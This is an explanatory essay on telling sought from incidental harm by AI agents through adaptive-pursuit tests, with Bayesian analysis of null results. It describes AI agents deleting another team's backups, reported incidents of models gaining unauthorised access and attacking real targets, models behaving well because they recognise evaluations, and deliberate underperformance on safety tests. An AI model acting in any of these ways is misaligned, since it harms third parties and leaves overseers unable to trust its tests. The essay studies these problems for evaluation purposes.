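# Why failure to pursue a harm adaptively does not prove the harm was incidental

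## What is a sought harm, and how does the test of adaptive pursuit work?

When an AI system causes harm, investigators usually want to know whether it was trying to. The question comes up most often with software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools, with little supervision. Such an agent can destroy data or break into another machine during an ordinary assignment, and the log of a single episode often fits several explanations. One way to choose between them is to run the episode again with an obstacle to the harm. An agent that gets around the obstacle has shown *adaptive pursuit*, which means it has changed its actions so that an outcome still happens after somebody obstructed, moved or undid it.

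The idea of a sought harm comes from the philosophy of action, and criminal lawyers have long used a similar one. Philosophers and lawyers both needed to distinguish what people aim at from what they merely bring about. The test they inspired is reasonable, but its positive and negative results are both easy to misread.

### Sought and incidental harm

A *sought harm* is one that a system acts to bring about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. An *incidental harm* is one that a system causes without choosing its action because of the harm.

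Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the line with a man called Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. If the car were doomed anyway, Bob would still want his fire. If the insurance money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone. So he was after the money, and the loss of the car was incidental. (The formal definition that they build on this thought comes up later, with the question of what behaviour can prove.)

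A harm counts as sought if the agent brings it about as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee by getting the beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. It resists on purpose, even if it needs to stay on only until the coffee arrives. Courts treat people the same way. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an English case of 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he hoped to achieve by it. An intended result can also be unpleasant. A patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth out intends the extraction without looking forward to it.

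"Incidental" harm includes both harm that a system never noticed and harm that it foresaw with near certainty, so it is not necessarily accidental or blameless. Ashton's example is someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money, with no wish to kill the passengers but knowing that they will almost certainly die. English courts have accepted that kind of foresight as enough for murder in certain cases, and the American Model Penal Code, a template that many states have adapted, ranks acting "knowingly" just below acting "purposely". An agent may even welcome an incidental harm. According to *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on criminal law, an effect that a person expects, and might even want, is still a side effect if she does not act in order to produce it.

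Even when the damage is the same, the distinction between sought and incidental harm matters, mostly because it bears on what happens next. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, separates deciding to bear a bad side effect from intending it. A decision ends deliberation and leaves the person willing to put up with the bad side effects of the chosen option, but that willingness then stays in the background. An intention continues to prompt and guide later reasoning and action. For someone who operates an AI system, the distinction affects whether the problem will go away when the task changes. An easier, harmless route to the goal should end an incidental harm, but a system that sought the harm for its own sake has a reason to turn that route down.

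The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* observes that agents who regret a harm will tend to avoid it or keep it small. But a harm can be incidental without being regretted, and a system indifferent to the harm will keep causing it as long as the harmful route is the easiest one.

An impression formed from reading the log is a poor substitute for a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one workman. Observers may say that person meant the workman to die if the purpose was to spare a rare wildflower, but deny it if the purpose was to save five people, even though his death plays the same causal role in both cases. Anyone who judges an AI system after a disaster is open to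 the same bias.

### Bratman's three marks and the two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives the most useful account of what intentions do. His book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of unfinished plans. He had already argued the core of this view in an earlier article, *Two Faces of Intention*, where he wrote that people are planning creatures who settle on things in advance, sometimes on one of several options that attract them equally, and that the plan then guides what they do in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not.

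On this view, an intention has three features. First, it requires finding a means, so a person who intends to be in Boston on Friday has to work out how to get there. Second, it rules out conflicting options, such as a Friday dinner in Chicago. Third, the person tracks whether the intended result is coming about and does something else if it is not. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) describe this last feature in lecture slides on practical reasoning, where they say that agents track the success of their intentions and are inclined to try again when an attempt fails.

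Bratman's own example is a pair of wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children, terrify the population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that this will kill the children in the school beside it, but after much worry he has concluded that the military gain outweighs their deaths. The children's deaths are a means for Terror Bomber and an expected side effect for Strategic Bomber. In the passage, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces at length, Bratman says he is less interested in the moral question than in the everyday psychology underneath it.

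Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full, which Strategic Bomber never needs to know. If headquarters proposes dropping leaflets that warn families to leave the district, Terror Bomber must object because the leaflets would empty the school, while Strategic Bomber can agree as long as nobody moves the munitions. If the school sends its pupils to a village ten miles away on the night before the raid, Terror Bomber changes course for the village, and Strategic Bomber still flies to the plant. If the enemy moved the munitions works instead, Strategic Bomber would follow the machinery, and Terror Bomber would still fly to the school.

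That is a real difference in what each man will do, but it depends on the pilots' options and beliefs. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci cites Bratman's later remark that the two have different options, and that Strategic Bomber might be just as ready to bomb the school if that were his only bombing option. Strategic Bomber may also spare the village only because he does not think that killing children would weaken the enemy. If so, Di Nucci points out in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, he might act as Terror Bomber did once he came to think it would. Calling a harm incidental therefore describes one action, given the options and beliefs behind it, and does not guarantee how the same agent would behave with worse options.

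### From the third mark to a test

Of the three marks, adjustment is the easiest to see from outside because it has to show up in conduct, whereas an agent may work out means and discard options entirely in its reasoning. Courts rely on conduct for much the same reason. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told his jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look for his intent, and had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

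The test turns the third mark into a procedure. The tester first describes the harm as an outcome, separately from the action that produced it. He then changes the situation so that the same action no longer leads to that outcome, but leaves another route to it open and keeps the system's assignment the same. He watches whether the system looks for the other route, since a system that sought the harm has a reason to do so, while the harm itself gives no such reason to a system that caused it incidentally.

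Someone who sought a harm only as a means may have only a weak reason to keep pursuing it when circumstances change. Di Nucci considers a version of the story in which both pilots believe that either killing the children or destroying the munitions would weaken the enemy. If the Terror Bomber found the school empty, he could bomb the munitions plant instead and serve his final purpose just as well. He would then make no effort to find the children, even though he had sought their deaths as a means.

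### The shared server

In a case closer to present-day software, several teams share a server whose disk is nearly full. One team tells an AI agent to free 200 gigabytes so that a large job can run. The agent deletes a 300-gigabyte folder, which turns out to hold the only backups of another team's work. The harm is that the other team can no longer recover its data.

At least three explanations fit the log:

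- **The agent wants the backups gone.** It may want this for its own sake, or as a means: without backups, say, the other team could not restart its jobs, and those jobs compete for the same machine.
- **The backups were in the way.** The agent wanted space, and the folder was the largest thing on the disk.
- **The agent has a habit.** Deleting files whose names end in ".bak" earned it good scores in training, and it now deletes them on sight, whatever this achieves.

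The agent certainly meant to delete the backups, which complicates the explanation that they were in the way. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney 2006) discusses Jonathan Bennett's claim that even Terror Bomber does not need dead civilians, only civilians who look dead. Delaney replies that Terror Bomber has to make them look dead somehow, and has chosen to do it by killing them. Mark Johnston offers a case that is harder to answer, in which an enemy in a fortress will surrender if his screens show nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The explosions persuade him without any contribution from the deaths.

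The server resembles Johnston's fortress. Deleting the files frees the space, and the other team's loss contributes nothing to that. If a second copy existed elsewhere, the disk would be just as empty and nobody would be worse off. Some readers will find it too generous to call a loss "incidental" when it follows so directly from a deliberate deletion. Delaney partly sympathizes, since he thinks certain effects lie too close to the chosen means for an agent to disown them, though he admits that nobody has found a precise standard for "too close". These readers may well be right about blame, but separating the deletion from the loss is better for prediction, because the files can be deleted from the disk without the other team losing them, and an agent that wanted only the space has no reason to mind when that happens.

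Suppose an administrator restores the server to its earlier state, makes the backup folder read-only and gives the agent the same assignment. Each explanation's prediction depends on what else is on the disk.

| Explanation | Old logs and caches would free enough space | Only the backups are large enough |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the backups gone | Looks for a way past the lock, for instance by changing the permissions, and keeps at it even after it has the 200 gigabytes | Looks for a way past the lock |
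| The backups were in the way | Deletes the logs and caches, then stops | Looks for a way past the lock, moves the backups to another machine, or reports that it cannot finish |
| It has a habit of deleting ".bak" files | Repeats the failed command, gives up, or deletes other ".bak" files regardless of their size | Does the same as when logs and caches are available |

The test can help distinguish an agent that wants the backups gone from one that only wants space when there are logs and caches to delete instead. Without them, both agents may type identical commands. The lock prevents an agent from deleting the other team's data, but also from freeing the space that data takes up, so an agent that attacks the lock could be trying to do either.

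### Two faulty inferences

People who run such tests are liable to draw a conclusion that the results do not support:

*It did not adapt, so the harm was incidental.*

This follows only if an agent that sought the harm would have adapted, and often it would not. An agent can want a result it is unable to get. Ashton mentions an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss; if he hits, he still intended to. Under English law, a person can even intend something impossible, so long as he believes it is possible. Similarly, an agent may want the backups gone but not know how to change a file permission, so it tries once, gets an error message and stops. An agent acting merely out of habit can leave exactly the same log. So can an agent that wanted the backups gone as a means of keeping the other team off the server, and that has since noticed an easier way to do it.

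The mirror image is no safer:

*It adapted, so the harm was sought.*

An agent that needs 200 gigabytes and can find them only in the backup folder will try to get around obstacles, even though the other team's loss is no part of its reason. It may also adapt out of habit if training taught it a stock response to a refused command, such as running it again with administrator rights. The obstacle may also give the agent a new motive. Strategic Bomber was not aiming at the school while he had a munitions plant to bomb. If a tester removes the plant and he then turns towards the school, the tester has learned what he does without a plant, but has not shown that he meant to kill the children on the original raid.

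## How much does a null result tell us?

A *null result* is a test outcome in which the system showed no adaptive pursuit. How strongly it counts against pursuit depends on how likely a pursuing system was to reveal itself in the test. A tester can estimate the strength of this evidence with a few rough numbers.

### Bayes' rule and the second copy

On the shared server, the lock blocked the agent's task along with the harm. For a cleaner test that blocks only the harm, the administrator could restore the server, copy the backups to another machine, and let the agent delete the original folder. The agent could then free its 200 gigabytes without the other team losing any data. Deleting the second copy would free no room on the full disk, so an agent would have little reason to delete it unless it wanted the other team to lose its data.

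Suppose the administrator has read the log of the original episode and puts the chance that the agent sought the loss at 30%. He runs the test, and the agent leaves the second copy alone. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the figure he should now hold. In its odds form it reads:

> odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% gives odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the harm was sought, divided by the probability of that result if the harm was incidental. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes it very unlikely that the harm was sought.

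To show pursuit, an agent has to notice that the other team can still recover its data, then find the second copy, then delete it. Suppose a weak agent wants the loss and has a 0.6 probability of noticing, a 0.5 probability of finding the copy if it notices, and a 0.4 probability of deleting the copy if it finds it. (All numbers here are invented.) The agent shows pursuit in 12% of tests (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) and produces a null result in the other 88%. An agent with no interest in the loss might still delete the copy by mistake or out of habit. If that happens in 2% of tests, it produces a null result in 98%.

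The likelihood ratio is 0.88 divided by 0.98, or about 0.90. It lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.38, and the probability from 30% to about 28%.

Of 1,000 episodes like this one, the agent sought the data loss in 300. The test detects 36 of those and gives a null result in the other 264. In the remaining 700 episodes, it gives 14 false alarms and 686 null results. The administrator has one of the 950 null results, and the agent sought the data loss in 264 of them, or 28%.

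An agent that manages each step with probability 0.95 shows pursuit on the same test about 86% of the time if it wants the loss, so the test misses only 43 of the 300 cases. A null result then lowers the administrator's estimate of the probability that the agent wants the loss from 30% to about 6%.

Improving the weak agent at a single step makes a null result only slightly more informative. If the agent always noticed that the data had survived, a null result would still leave a 26% chance that the harm was intended. If it also always found the copy, it would delete it in only 40% of tests, and a null result would leave a 21% chance. Agents fail at such steps for many reasons, including missing tools and bad planning.

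A positive result from the weak agent would be much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by six and raising the administrator's estimate from 30% to 72%. Before the test, he could already expect a null result 95 times in 100, so he learns little when he gets one. The 72% depends heavily on the guess about how often indifferent agents delete the copy. If they did so 6% of the time, it would drop to 46%, though the estimate after a null result would hardly change.

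Two investigators who read the same log may disagree about the 30% starting probability. They can still agree on how much the null result should change the odds, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the starting probability.

| Probability of a sought harm before the test | After a null result from the weak agent | After a null result from the strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 2% |
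| 30% | 28% | 6% |
| 60% | 57% | 18% |

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting something that is there. The server test has a power of 12% with the weak agent and 86% with the strong agent. With a false alarm rate of 2%, a null result halves the odds of a sought harm when power is 51%, and cuts them to a tenth when power is about 90%. To lower the probability of a sought harm from 30% to 1% in one test, the administrator would need power of nearly 98%.

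Medical researchers have often ignored statistical power, and many trials enrol too few patients to detect a difference that exists. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. They cite a survey of 71 trials that found no significant difference and were published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

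One trial they describe compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result if the difference the researchers cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But at the conventional threshold, a trial of two equally effective treatments also produces a significant result 5% of the time. The null result was therefore just as likely if the treatments differed by that much as if they didn't differ at all, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it was not evidence for either conclusion.

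Taken literally, though, the maxim in Altman and Bland's title is false, as the philosopher of science Elliott Sober pointed out. If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking and not finding it must make the hypothesis at least slightly less probable, because the probability before a test is an average of the probabilities that might follow it. On the server, the administrator has a 5% chance of ending at 72% and a 95% chance of ending at 28%, and the weighted average is the 30% he started with. Sober's charitable reading of the maxim is that absence of evidence is usually *weak* evidence of absence. It can be strong evidence when the test had power. Altman and Bland were criticizing trials that had very little power, so they and Sober disagree less than it seems.

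The maxim still has some force for another reason. An administrator who merely guessed the figures 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 can only guess how much he can learn from his null result. If he thinks his agent is equally likely to be the weak one or the strong one, a null result leaves him at 18%. He would do better to measure the agent's ability first, using a matched test with a harmless goal (a positive control).

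Geologists have a similar problem, since the evidence they look for may never have formed or may have worn away. Brewer defends their practice of treating absent evidence as evidence of absence, partly because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect a theory to what they should find. In the server case, these assumptions are that the agent noticed the data had survived and could reach the second copy. Investigators may be able to tell from the log which of these was false.

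A search through old logs also has statistical power, which can be lower than the searchers think. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

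The second null result deserves more trust because the search was wider and found all four cases it should have found. But four is a small sample. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### Rare behaviour and the 122 runs

Even a system with all the necessary ability may use it in only a few runs. In July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of one security challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. It found no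 resulting real-world harm.

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, a tester who did ten more runs would miss the behaviour entirely about 43% of the time, because 0.918 to the tenth power is about 0.43. The tester would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the rate were 1%, that would take about 300 runs.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the 8.2% pools runs that differed a great deal. Nine of the ten came from 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth came from 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten further runs would all be clean about 10% of the time at Mythos 5's rate and about 75% of the time at GPT-5.6 Sol's.

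The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It also counted unsanctioned actions, which are not the same as harms the agents sought, and by its account the agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set.

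The other five models had 44 runs between them, all clean. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model with exactly Mythos 5's rate would have nine clean runs about 12% of the time. A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. In simulated replications of the evaluation, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar results.

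A tester can report the highest rate of a behavior that the results still allow, instead of reporting that the model "does not" do it. Altman and Bland recommend the equivalent in medicine. Their 2004 letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, discusses a trial whose researchers had concluded that removing the adenoids is not effective against repeated ear infections. The trial's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with its data, still included an 18% absolute reduction in risk. For an AI system, if the runs are independent, ten clean runs are compatible in the same loose sense with a rate of up to 26% per run, and a hundred clean runs with a rate of up to 3%.

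A tester can also gain statistical power by starting closer to the decision being studied. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. At a rate of 83%, two replays would both show no attack only 3% of the time. Starting there resembles telling the server agent where the second copy is. The tester learns how often the model goes ahead from that point, but still has to find out how often it would get there by itself.

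### When one limit causes every failure

All these calculations for repeated runs treat the runs as independent. But if the weak agent on the server has no tool for looking at other machines, it will fail to find the second copy in every run, and the administrator will learn almost nothing from the twentieth null result that he didn't learn from the first.

How much repeating the test helps depends on which of the agent's limits persist from run to run. The weak agent shows pursuit in 12% of first tests, which could happen in three ways. Its success at each step may vary by chance from run to run. Or its ability to notice that the data survived may be fixed, with a 60% chance that it always notices and a 40% chance that it never does, while its success at the other steps varies. Or everything may be fixed, with a 12% chance that it always succeeds and an 88% chance that it never does. The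 table gives the probability that the harm was sought, starting from 30%. For simplicity, false alarms are also fixed, so two in a hundred indifferent agents would delete the second copy every time.

| Null results in a row | Every step varies | Noticing is fixed, the rest varies | Everything is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 5 | 19% | 21% | 28% |
| 20 | 3% | 15% | 28% |

If noticing is fixed, more runs will not bring the figure below about 15%, because an agent that never notices that the data survived will never look for it. The administrator sees the same twenty null results in both columns, so he cannot tell from them which column applies. To find out, he has to change the suspected cause, for instance by giving the agent a list of the other machines, and see whether its behaviour changes.

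Weak studies together give stronger evidence when their weaknesses are independent. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, and doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value. An overview of all the trials found that it reduced deaths by 22%. Most of the trials had been too small to detect the effect reliably, but bad luck in one trial doesn't affect the next, so combining them helped. If all of them had given the drugs too late to work, the combined result would also have missed the benefit.

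With language models, the test itself may be the shared cause, because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave well in every run. On the server, if an agent that wanted the loss always held back under test, the administrator's estimate would stay at just over 30% however many times he repeated the test.

AISI raises this possibility about its own tests of whether models undermine safety research. It does not conclude that they never would in real conditions, partly because models may behave differently when they know they are being evaluated and partly because it tried only a limited number of scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI, which investigated the Mythos 5 incident, disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were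 being evaluated. Good behaviour is more likely to carry over to real work if it comes from training than if it depends on recognising the test, and running the same evaluation again would not show which explanation is right.

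## How can limited ability hide real pursuit?

An agent that wants the other team to lose its data may leave the second copy alone because it is unable to adapt. To adapt, it has to notice that the loss has not happened, know what else would cause it, find a way to bring about one of those causes, and carry it out. The invented probabilities for the weak agent (0.6, 0.5 and 0.4) reduced these requirements to three numbers. In practice, an agent can fail at each requirement in several ways, and some of these failures leave the same log that an indifferent agent would.

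### Four places to fail on the server

The agent could easily miss that a copy of the backups survives. Its delete command succeeds and frees 300 gigabytes of disk space. The screen shows the same thing as in the original episode, when the deletion destroyed the only backups. An agent that wanted the loss would therefore think it had succeeded, and stop. To find out otherwise, it would have to look for signs such as a record of the copying job.

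Whether an agent looks for such signs depends partly on what its training demanded. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents that see only part of their surroundings need a memory that distinguishes hidden differences to perform well on average at tasks that depend on them. The proof covers only the differences that the tasks test, so an agent that never had to check whether a deletion was final may be unable to keep track of that.

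Even if the agent notices, because it reads a message in which the other team mentions restoring a file, it still has to know what would cause the loss. It may assume that the team rebuilt the file from raw data, and so see no point in looking for a copy. Or it may know about the copy but not that its only decryption key is on the first server, where a single command would make the copy useless.

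A false picture of the world can make a determined agent look aimless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map from a model's internal activity as it navigated a grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

An agent with accurate knowledge may still fail to find a way to achieve its goal. For example, it may know that deleting the copy on the archive machine would achieve this, but it needs the machine's address and an account with permission to delete. A poor planner tries its own password, is refused and gives up, even though a maintenance script in a shared folder has all the access the agent needs.

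Finally, the agent may find the script but bungle the job, for instance by mistyping a path and deleting an empty folder. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) isolates this kind of failure by giving agents accurate high-level plans from humans and testing only the execution. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, adds that current agents have limited ability to detect and undo early mistakes. Long tasks therefore go wrong more often than they would if the error rate per step were constant.

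These failures can leave different evidence in the log. If an agent never notices the surviving data, or misunderstands why it survived, the log may show no sign of pursuit. But if the agent searches for the copy, or tries a password and fails, it has changed its conduct because the data survived. A tester who counts only successful deletions misses that evidence.

### What an agent has to know in order to adapt

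Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it adapts well to a large enough set of changes. Such a model represents which things affect which others, and how strongly. Adapting means pursuing a goal competently after the environment has changed. They measure competence by *regret*, which is how far an agent's average result falls short of the best that any policy (a rule mapping observations to actions) could achieve. Lower regret requires a more accurate model, and for almost all environments of the kind they study, zero regret requires an exact one.

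One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received treatment. She cannot experiment on them, so she has to know what the treatment does to their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees.

The proof infers this kind of knowledge from an agent's choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug does an ill patient as much good as it does a healthy patient harm. The doctor cannot tell the patients apart, so she prescribes the drug to a group only if she thinks more than half of them are ill. An observer now mixes patients from the treated ward with patients who are certainly ill, and finds that she starts prescribing when the certainly ill make up 37.5% of the group. She must think that half the group is ill at that point, so the other 12.5 percentage points have to come from the treated patients. They make up 62.5% of the group, so she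 must think one in five of them is still ill, which shows how well she thinks the treatment works. Richens and Everitt show that an observer who asks enough questions of this sort can recover the entire causal model, including causes that the agent never observes directly.

Causing a harm once takes far less ability than adapting when someone tries to prevent it. The server agent needed at most one correct belief, that deleting the folder would remove the data, and an agent acting out of habit would not need even that. To get around whatever an administrator might do next, the server agent would have to understand how copies, machines and permissions affect one another. The original harm is therefore poor evidence that the agent could have adapted, even if it sought the harm.

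The theorem concerns agents that cope with a very wide range of changes, so it does not predict the outcome of any single test. An agent with a poor model may still get past one obstacle by luck or habit. Richens and Everitt also assume that somebody has told the agent what changed. This makes their conclusion stronger, because an agent that has to discover the change for itself needs at least as much knowledge. If the administrator announced that the backups now exist on another machine, the agent would not have to notice the change, but it would still have to understand what follows from it.

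Their proof also leaves out cases, such as the server, in which the agent's own actions change the environment that determines its success. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to these cases. In a related setting, Nayebi assumes low regret on average rather than on every task, and finds that the agent's model must be more accurate as tasks get longer. An agent needs no accurate model for one-step tasks, since a fixed response may do well enough.

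### Separating ability from effort

Even an agent with the necessary knowledge and skill may not use them fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of its ability a model puts to work. They call this *goal-directedness*, and define it as follows:

> goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return at full use of ability − random return)

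The *return* is the total reward an agent collects in a task. Each term is an average over many runs. The score is 1 if the agent did as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it did no better than an agent choosing actions at random. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

One of their tasks asks the agent to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks vary in height between 5 and 10 centimetres, with every height in that range equally likely. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 17. Suppose two agents both build towers that average 15.9 centimetres, and that one of them is much better at measuring than the other. (The agents' figures are invented.)

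| | Good at measuring | Poor at measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Random return | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Return at full use of ability | 16.8 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Actual return | 15.9 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5 | 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 |

The towers are equally tall, but the agent that measures well achieved only half the improvement over chance that it could have, while the clumsy agent achieved all it could.

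Nobody can directly observe the return an agent would get if it used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting the task into subtasks. In the tower task, which they call Information Gathering, the agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For a 9-centimetre block, that is 0.9 centimetres for one reading and 0.3 for the average of nine. In the matching subtask, the agent only has to work out the height of one block. The researchers record its errors and use them in 10,000 simulated rounds of the larger task. In each round, they add a recorded error to each block's true height, pick the two blocks that then look tallest, and record the true heights of those two. The average is an estimate of how well the agent would do if it measured as carefully in the larger task as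 in the subtask.

They apply the same method to three other tasks in this simulated world of blocks, or *blocksworld*:

- **Cognitive Effort** gives the agent the heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The subtasks are listing the possible arrangements, calculating how high the towers in each would be, and picking the best.
- **Plan and Execute** also requires the agent to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
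- **The Combined task** hides the heights again, so the agent has to measure, plan and build.

The team ran eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had 30 runs per task with three, four and five blocks. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out of the results because they often made up the environment's replies.

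### Fewer measurements in a larger task

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and the researchers could not be certain that they fell short.

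A larger task also produces a longer transcript, and language models often do worse with longer text. To test whether this explained the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues ran the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when given the larger task directly, so length could not account for the whole shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, because the longer conversation did lower its performance in the Combined task with four or more blocks.

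The Plan and Execute task separated performance from goal-directedness most clearly. No model did it perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers about as well within the larger task as when building was tested separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly flawless when the researchers told them what to build, but they did no better than the other models on the larger task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Poor performance alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is doing its best with limited ability or making little use of greater skill.

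This matters for anyone who estimates the power of a harm test by checking an agent's skills separately. If the strong server agent managed each step only 80% of the time when it had to string the steps together, the test's power would be 51% instead of 86%. After a null result, the chance that the harm was sought would then be 18%, rather than the 6% the administrator thought.

Everitt and colleagues also tried a test that comes close to adaptive pursuit. They asked the models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed when it reached a certain height. A model could then give up or start again. Because it had just shown that it could stack blocks, giving up pointed to a lack of effort more than a lack of skill. The models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Persistence is also ambiguous, because a model might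 keep stacking only because it is stuck in a loop. The researchers note that weaker models sometimes repeated the same output over and over when measuring.

Effort changed somewhat with the instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the Information Gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring skill allowed. So the wording of an assignment could affect how hard a server agent pursues a harm, even if the agent's goals and skills stay the same.

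The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But every task involved blocks, and the team would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of fields. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on newer models. The closest follow-up, by Arghal and colleagues, tested only GPT-OSS-20B, on a different task. It supports the general warning that consistent failure may reflect weak ability, but it cannot show whether current models still measure less carefully than they could.

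### Does the method work for a harm?

Everitt and colleagues knew which goal to measure because they had written it into the prompt. Their scores do not cover goals a model picked up in training. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one reading may be serving those goals very well.

On the server, nobody told the agent to destroy data, and the administrator is trying to find out whether doing so is one of its goals. He could still put the suspected goal into the formula by scoring a run as 1 if the other team loses its data and 0 otherwise. A low score could then come either from an agent without that goal or from one that has it but gives priority to finishing its assignment. He would also need to know what the agent could do when trying its hardest. If he asks it to destroy as much data as it can, it may refuse, and he would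 learn nothing about its skill. He can avoid that problem with a positive control, such as asking it to find and delete a dummy file on another machine.

The method also assumes that small subtasks demand less motivation than whole tasks. If an agent holds back effort on the subtasks too, the researchers underestimate its ability and its score comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption, because otherwise the models would have seemed fully goal-directed or the length of the transcript would have explained the shortfall. That is decent evidence that the models tried harder on the subtasks, but it does not show that they tried as hard as they could. The team also uses the number of readings a model takes in the height subtask as a second measure of goal-directedness, which makes sense only if effort varies there as well.

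The worst case for a harm test is an agent with a reason to look weak. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with bad goals might deliberately fail a safety evaluation if failing served those goals. If such an agent also did badly on the dummy file, the administrator would attribute its null result to inability and would not know how much it could really do.
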